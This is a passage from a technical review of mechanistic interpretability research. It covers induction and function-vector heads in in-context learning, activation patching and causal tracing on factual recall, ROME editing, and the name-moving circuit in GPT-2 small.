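The in-context learning score gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this score more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt therefore recommend calling the score the *token-loss difference*. They think their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues mainly because of the choice of measure.

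The comparison favours function-vector heads because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot answers, but select induction heads for where they attend on random text. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads matter more in few-shot tasks, even new ones. The control also leaves intact the heads that rank highly on both scores, so it cannot show which mechanism makes those heads useful.

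*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the experiment in three other models and found the same contrast between the two measures. But ablating a large share of the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the models that had gained layers during training, or that ran layers repeatedly, than in the ordinary model. Few-shot learning may therefore depend more on induction heads in some architectures than in others.

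### Training a model with less reason to copy

Induction heads could still be necessary for few-shot learning to develop, even if a trained model can perform few-shot tasks without them. This would fit Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. In the Pythia models they studied, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared.

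Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by weakening induction during training. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained normally. The other, Hapax, was not trained to predict tokens that an induction head could have copied, which made up 31.7% of the total. For example, if "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" in a text, Hapax was not trained to predict it after a later "Mrs".

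Hapax developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens does not by itself explain this difference. In a shorter control run that ignored the same number of tokens at random, repetition accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax at the same stage.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require a new answer rather than a copied one, such as naming the capital of a country. Hapax averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers removed examples that contained the correct answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and Hapax rose to 22.1%. Much of the ordinary model's apparent success therefore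 came from copying.

The in-context learning score rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as it had for Olsson and colleagues, but got worse in Hapax. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared. This suggests the rise mainly reflects the model learning to copy.

Function-vector heads still formed in Hapax and were important for its few-shot accuracy, so they can develop without strong induction heads, at least in a model of this size. Weak induction heads might still be necessary, because Hapax never lost them completely. The main results also come from one training run per model, and both models were poor at most of the tasks.

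### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Induction may also involve more than one kind of head. The French phrase "pommes de terre" and its translation "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens, so a head cannot translate between them by copying one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy the meaning of a whole word.

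Feucht and colleagues used words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose a text contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then repeats this sequence up to and including "w". They saved each head's output at the token just before the second "w", inserted it into a run in which the first half of the text was different, and measured the probability of "ax", which is two tokens ahead of that position. A head that raises this probability must carry information about more than the next token. They call such heads *concept induction heads*. They found *token induction heads* similarly, by measuring the effect on the next token in random text.

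Token induction heads and concept induction heads hardly overlapped in the four models tested, which had about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They also attended to different tokens. When Llama 2 was about to copy "windowpane", token induction heads attended to its first token, "window", and concept induction heads to its last, "ane".

Ablating Llama 2's strongest concept induction heads made it worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When its strongest token induction heads were ablated instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. The results for token induction heads were less clear in Pythia.

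With 32 token induction heads ablated, the models often paraphrased text they were supposed to repeat exactly. Llama 2 changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a single line with the same meaning.

By patching between translation prompts, Feucht and colleagues also showed that concept induction heads supply a word's meaning, while function-vector heads supply the task. They saved the outputs of concept induction heads while Llama 2 translated a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model answered with the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

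The separation is imperfect. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. Function-vector heads may do a more abstract kind of induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and *symbolic induction heads*, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA regardless of which tokens A and B stand for.

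The paper tested this link in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Without examples, the model completed ABA patterns correctly 1% of the time, and adding a function vector raised this to 86%. With the symbolic induction heads ablated, the function vector still raised accuracy to 65%. For ABB patterns, ablating these heads did not change the vector's effect. The function vector can therefore largely replace the output of these heads, as expected if they help produce it.

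### How reliable function vectors are

Todd and colleagues found function vectors in a small number of models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried the method on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks such as giving antonyms and past tenses. They added each function vector to prompts without examples and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples.

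With standard settings, the function vector recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching for the best number of heads and the best strength for each combination raised this to 52%. Even then, the function vector recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in nearly a quarter of the combinations.

Some tasks also needed many more heads than expected. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for naming capital cities had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. This counts against any claim that a small set of function-vector heads drives few-shot learning in every model. But a vector can also fail because researchers add it in the wrong place or at the wrong strength, so its failure does not prove that the model represents the task in some other way.

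Rephrasing the prompt causes less trouble. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The antonym templates, for example, included "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". The study extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the others in six models, for a total of 4,032 template pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors produced the right answer 74% of the time both on their own template and on other templates. English-to-Spanish translation showed the largest drop in that model, from 83% to 66%.

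The differences between models were much greater. Vectors for naming a word's category reached 90% accuracy in Gemma 2 9B but only 9% in Llama 3.1 8B. A vector that failed on a new template had usually also worked poorly on its own template.

Nadaf calculated his vectors differently, by subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with examples. Each vector therefore includes the effects of every head and MLP layer before the point where he measured the residual stream. His results support the idea that models represent tasks as directions in the residual stream, but they do not show which heads produce those directions.

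### What each side can still claim

The evidence for induction heads is strongest where a model can reuse earlier text. They are important for repeating exact sequences and for lowering the loss late in a long text, including in models with billions of parameters. But even when in-context learning is measured by that reduction in loss, the evidence does not establish that induction heads supply most of it in large models. Yin and Steinhardt showed the weaker claim that induction heads affect the in-context learning score more than function-vector heads do.

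The evidence suggests that few-shot learning depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, especially when the answer does not appear in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova's results don't contradict this, because every label in their tasks could appear among the examples and they did not control for heads that act as both types. Repeating their ablations while leaving the function-vector heads intact would show how much of the drop in performance came from losing induction. Until then, the claim that induction heads contribute nothing of their own to few-shot learning is also too strong.

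The disagreement is partly about what counts as induction. If the term includes heads that copy meanings or continue abstract patterns, there is good evidence for inexact matching. But many of those heads do not stand out on repeated random tokens, the test that Olsson and colleagues used to define induction heads.

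## Activation patching on factual recall

Researchers find function-vector heads with a form of activation patching. Studies of how models complete factual sentences such as "The Colosseum is in" established many of the method's rules and revealed several of its pitfalls. Factual sentences suit patching because it is easy to write a second one that differs only in its subject.

### One experiment, step by step

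Let "The Colosseum is in" be the *clean prompt* and "The Louvre is in" the *corrupted prompt*. Each landmark again counts as one token, so the positions in the two prompts line up. A patching experiment then has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states, such as the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
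3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one state with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every state of interest, which is called a sweep.

In a 48-layer model, a sweep over the residual stream at these four positions takes 192 patched runs.

To compare results across prompts, researchers put the effect on a common scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in the logit difference (LD) by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

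$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and +2 in the patched run. The recovery is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A state that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1. The score is negative if a state pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

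Two results of the sweep are certain in advance. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so replacing the embedding at that position turns the corrupted run into the clean one, and recovery is 1. Patching the final state at "in" also gives a recovery of 1, because the model computes its logits from that state alone. The results in between show at which layers the information leaves the landmark's position and arrives at the last one.

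Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then individual MLP layers and attention heads, and finally using path patching, which lets a change reach only chosen later components.

### Origins and names

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took the idea from the statistics of cause and effect in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In the textbook example, a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, a neuron or an attention head can similarly carry part of the input's effect on the output.

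Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one attention head, they kept "nurse" in the text and gave the head the value it has when the text says "man".

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) call the same operation an *interchange intervention* in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They used it to compare a network with a simple causal model of the task. They swapped a state in the network and the matching variable in the causal model, then checked whether both gave the same output.

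Other names for activation patching include *resample ablation* and *causal tracing*. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for any experiment that restores clean states, while others use it only for a version that corrupts the prompt with random noise.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Inserting clean states into a corrupted run is called *denoising*, and it tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer. In *noising*, researchers insert states from "The Louvre is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" and look for those that disrupt the answer "Rome". This tests whether the model needs the state that was replaced to keep the answer.

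These tests can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. C needs clean input from both A and B if it is an AND gate, but from only one of them if it is an OR gate.

| Component patched | AND gate, denoising | AND gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | OR gate, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
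| A alone | No effect | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer | No effect |
| B alone | No effect | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer | No effect |
| C alone | Restores the answer | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer | Breaks the answer |

Denoising A in the AND gate has no effect because B is still corrupted, and noising A in the OR gate has no effect because B still works. In both cases, a sweep finds only C.

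Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND gate with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't help, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, since its saved value already reflects both words. A researcher who used only denoising might conclude that no other component matters. Noising would also find the head and the embeddings.

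OR gates arise when a model has redundant components, such as two heads that can each supply the answer. Noising one of them may then have little effect, even if the model normally relies on it.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the same limits for whole circuits made of such gates. It also defines a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute part of the output, and proves that patching in either direction finds all of its inputs. ADDER gates may be common, because components write to the residual stream by addition. But a researcher can't know in advance which gates a model contains, so it makes sense to run both tests.

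### Choosing the second prompt and the measure

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in ..." tests where the model determines which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve.

Activation patching can't detect parts of the computation that both prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A sweep on this pair can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a question about political leaders or make the answer a country, because these do the same thing in both runs. A component with a recovery of 0 may therefore still be useful for the task.

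They suggest making small changes to the prompt when exploring, so that each result has a narrow meaning. To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, put corrupted states into all the components outside it, and check that the behaviour persists.

Measuring a patch's effect by accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose one patch raises the logit difference ("Rome" minus "Paris") from −4 to −1, and adding a second raises it to +2. Each patch adds 3, but accuracy changes only with the second, when "Rome" overtakes "Paris", so measuring by accuracy would attribute the whole effect to the second patch. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly for this reason.

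Even the logit difference can make damage look like recovery. If a patch destroys all information about the landmark and leaves "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely, the difference rises from −4 to 0. The formula above gives a recovery of 0.5, although the patch has restored nothing about the Colosseum. Checking the two logits separately would reveal the error.

### Tracing facts to the middle MLP layers

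The best-known application is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studies where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Space Needle", instead of using a second prompt. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Over 1,000 facts, it lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The paper then restored clean states one at a time and measured how much of this probability came back.

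Restoring late-layer states at the last token of the prompt had a large effect, as expected. Unexpectedly, so did restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject ("le", if "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le"). Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

To separate the effects of the MLP layers and attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of only one at a time. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored about ten adjacent layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. In another test, they restored an early state at that token but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values.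 Restoring the early state then lost its effect, which is good evidence that the state works through those MLP layers.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the last token of the prompt. The decisive token was usually the last one in the subject's name, but when the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, it was "Windows".

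Meng and colleagues then tested the idea by changing weights. Their method, *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key $k_*$ is the vector that the layer normally feeds into this matrix at the end of the subject's name. They search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then store it with

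$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur, and the formula uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible.

On a test set of 7,500 false statements, the edited model ranked the new answer above the true one every time, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it ranked the true answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer also inserted the new answers, but lowered this last figure to 40.4%.

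Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the site they had found by tracing. They took this agreement as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### How noise, windows and probability shaped the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment with two ways of corrupting the prompt. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with matching subjects, so they could compare adding random noise with swapping in the other prompt's subject, such as "Louvre" for "Colosseum". When they restored five adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but only faintly with swapped subjects. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

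The researchers suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers swapped the names, these heads attended just as strongly to the new correct name. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

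The disruption from noise was also harder to reverse. Restoring the heads that normally guide the copying heads gave a recovery of only 0.49 with noise, compared with 1.04 with swapped names. In some arithmetic tasks, swapped prompts also produced a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever a suitable second prompt exists, though they don't say that results from noise are illusory.

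The measure affected which tokens looked important. They added up the effects at the subject's last token over all layers and divided by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompt with noise and measured how patching changed the probability of the correct answer. If the logit difference is used instead of probability, with the same kind of corruption, the last subject token matters less than the middle ones, so its apparent importance is partly due to the choice of metric.

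Probability can also miss components that reduce the score of the correct answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. In the sentence-completion task, two heads reduce the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda found both with the logit difference, but only one when they used probability with swapped names.

Finally, they examined restoring several layers at once. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, patching single MLP layers produced only a weak peak. Restoring three, five or ten layers together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or patching them all may keep corrupted information out of the whole window. In both cases, the peak should be attributed to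 the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

These results mean that the narrow site in the original heat maps looks sharp partly because of the experimenters' choices, but they don't rule out a role for the MLP layers in factual recall.

### Editing a fact where tracing doesn't find it

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a layer chosen from average tracing results, but for many individual facts the tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 16 to 20.

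*Does Localization Inform Editing?* measures, for each fact, the tracing effect at nine layers and how successfully ROME inserts a false answer at each. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

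Meng and colleagues had found agreement because they compared averages over many facts. Such an average can help identify a good layer for editing in general without being informative about any particular fact.

One weakness is that ROME hardly ever failed, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. But the result held when Hase and colleagues also measured whether an edit carried over to rephrased prompts and left facts about similar subjects unchanged. It also held for other editing methods, for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset.

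They then tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The best match came when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost what tracing does. Even then, tracing explained only an additional 3% of the variation.

This result refutes the assumption that a trace shows which layer to edit. It also undermines a common argument for localization claims. Researchers edit the place they identified and treat success as proof that the fact was stored there, but the same edit might have worked almost anywhere.

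The traces could still be correct despite this result, because tracing measures which states carry information about the answer while the model runs, whereas editing tests which weights can change that answer. Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others add.

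In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used activation patching to study how factual recall builds up across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a set of layers that was enough to produce "German", but no longer enough if any layer was removed. They patched the layers outside the set with activations from the same prompt with "Bill Gates" in place of "Angela Merkel".

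These sets had 5.91 members on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a member. In about 80% of cases in each model, the researchers also found a second set, usually longer and deeper, that produced the same answer. They propose that an edit can succeed at any step the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored. It is unclear whether the models use the second sets in ordinary runs or only when an experiment blocks the first.

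The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. These are only a few examples, but a method that finds where a fact is stored should not depend so heavily on phrasing.

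The mismatch between tracing and editing doesn't occur in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong traces were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the traces had faded. These figures compare averages for each layer, so they don't contradict the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J.

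### How a fact reaches the last token

A trace can show that information is present at the subject's position, but the model gives its answer at the last token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) investigated how the information reaches that token. Only attention can carry information between positions, so they blocked attention from one position to another and checked whether the model's predictions got worse. Bogdan and colleagues later used a similar method on whole sentences.

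"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocks the connection between two tokens by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. It does this in every head, over nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, for about 1,200 prompts per model. One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

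Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which state what is being asked, lowered it by 35–45%. This second effect peaked in earlier layers, even when the subject came last in the sentence. Information about the kind of fact requested therefore seems to reach the last token before the fact itself does.

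Geva and colleagues also examined the information at the subject's last token. They multiplied the residual stream there by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final layer's output, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia text about the subject. Zeroing ten early MLP layers at that position cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

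So the MLP layers gather many facts about the subject before the model selects one, and attention appears to do most of the selecting. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL wrote to the last position a vector whose top token was the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before attention selected it, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens at the subject's position, so the heads weren't simply copying the top-ranked token.

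Some attention heads may store facts themselves. When attention produced the answer, Geva and colleagues searched the heads' OV circuits for a direct link from one of the subject's tokens to the answer. They found one in 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. These figures are approximate because the search used plain token embeddings, but they are evidence against the idea that only MLP layers store facts.

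Blocking attention between two positions doesn't always stop the model from using the information, which may have already moved to another position in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to reduce this leakage, but didn't eliminate it. A large drop in the probability of the correct answer is good evidence that a connection matters, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

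Whether MLP or attention layers have the strongest effects also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on several model families. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, the early MLP layers had the strongest effects at the subject's last token, consistent with earlier work. In a small Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had the strongest effects.

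Choe and colleagues' tests disagreed at first. Restoring the early attention layers in the Qwen-based models had a large effect, but holding those layers at their corrupted values while restoring other states made little difference. They attributed the disagreement to the second test not suppressing attention completely. They then zeroed the outputs of several layers, as Geva and colleagues had done, and the results supported the role of attention. Zeroing can do unrelated damage, so the evidence for Qwen is weaker than if all the tests had agreed.

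## Combining the methods: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

The patching experiments on factual recall identified layers and positions that matter, but mostly did not show what each attention head does there. Wang and colleagues worked out what the heads do for one kind of sentence in GPT-2 small. They found the important heads by patching, used attention patterns to guess what each one does, and checked some of the guesses against the weights. Several of the heads were induction heads, though they were not doing what induction heads usually do.

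The task is to supply the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice. Wang and colleagues built such prompts from 15 templates, using random single-token names, places and objects and putting the first two names in both orders. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the repeated name's on average, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, since many words other than a name can come next.

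A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The question was whether the model does something like this and, if so, which heads are involved.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, which may pass through many later heads. *Path patching* measures only the effect that a sending head $h$ has on a chosen receiver $R$. The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, or the queries, keys or values of particular later heads. The method takes four runs:

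1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a second prompt and save the output of $h$.
3. Run the original prompt again with the output of $h$ from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its saved output from step 1, but let the MLP layers and layer normalisation respond to the change. Record what $R$ would now be.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only $R$ with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond as usual.

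The effect of the path is the average change in the logit difference (LD) between the two candidate names:

$$\text{effect}(h \to R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{LD}_{\text{step 4}} - \text{LD}_{\text{step 1}}\right]$$

A large negative value means the model relies on this path to get the right name. Because step 3 freezes the other heads, the change cannot reach $R$ through them. It can still pass through MLP layers, so this "direct" effect is broader than the one direct logit attribution measures.

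The second prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice and there is no right answer. If the second prompt were instead "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", a head that only signals that some name has occurred twice would have the same output on both prompts, and patching would miss it.

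Wang and colleagues used three-name prompts for mean ablation too, because an average over the original prompts would still contain the information that a name occurs twice. They averaged each template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

### The heads that write the answer

The search started at the output and moved backwards. Path patching from each head at the last token to the logits singled out a few heads in the final layers. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

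The next step was to examine where the three helpful heads attend. At the last token, they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. Across 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

That correlation only covers what the heads do in these sentences. For a more general test, the researchers calculated a *copy score* from each head's OV circuit. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head were attending only to that position, and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name was among the five highest logits. All three heads, called *name mover heads*, scored above 95%, against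 less than 20% for an average head.

The two heads with the opposite effect also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these *negative name mover heads* had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

### How the name movers avoid "John"

A name mover would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so something must direct its attention to "Mary". Its values seem to carry only the name. Its key at "Mary" cannot reflect the repetition of "John", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the second "John" comes later. The remaining candidate is the query at the last token.

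Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries and found four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. In these heads' attention patterns, the last token gave the second "John" an average weight of 0.51. Patching the paths from all four heads at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called the four heads *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject.

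An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from the word "John" (a token signal) or from the place where "John" first appeared (a position signal). To separate the two signals, the researchers returned to ordinary activation patching and replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", inverts the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. Putting new names in the same positions preserves the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. The table gives the logit difference of "Mary" over "John" for each combination.

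| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two effects describes these results well:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary", although the input text is unchanged. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, now uses these two signals as its reference account of the task.

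The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Patching from prompts with a longer opening, which moved both names but kept the distance between them, left the logit difference at 3.57.

### Induction heads in an unexpected role

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so an earlier head must have brought that position to the second "John". The S-inhibition heads then read it through their values. This is V-composition, which had seemed unimportant in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues.

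Path patching into those values identified four heads, which form two pairs based on their attention patterns. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. These are *duplicate-token heads*, and they also attend strongly to the previous copy of the current token on repeated random tokens.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend instead to "went", the word after the first "John". An induction head would do the same, so Wang and colleagues ran the standard tests on repeated random text. Both heads were among the five with the highest induction scores in the model, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the correct next token. Path patching into their keys then led to heads 2.2 and 4.11, which had the highest previous-token scores in the model. So GPT-2 small contains the two-step circuit known from the toy model.

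In the usual account, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the probability of "went", which doesn't help the model choose a name at the end of the sentence. To find out what information the S-inhibition heads get from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the researchers replaced the outputs of those earlier heads with their outputs on altered prompts. Altering the position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. In this task, then, the induction heads carry information about whether and where a name has occurred before, rather than supplying the next word.

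Someone who recognised the mechanism could correctly predict where these heads attend and which earlier heads they depend on, but would misjudge their purpose here. How the heads encode the position is still unclear, because the researchers did not analyse the heads' weights the way Elhage and colleagues had in the toy model.

Three more heads had weaker or less tidy attention patterns and acted through the S-inhibition heads' keys. With these and eight backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

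| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Marks the word as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
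| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
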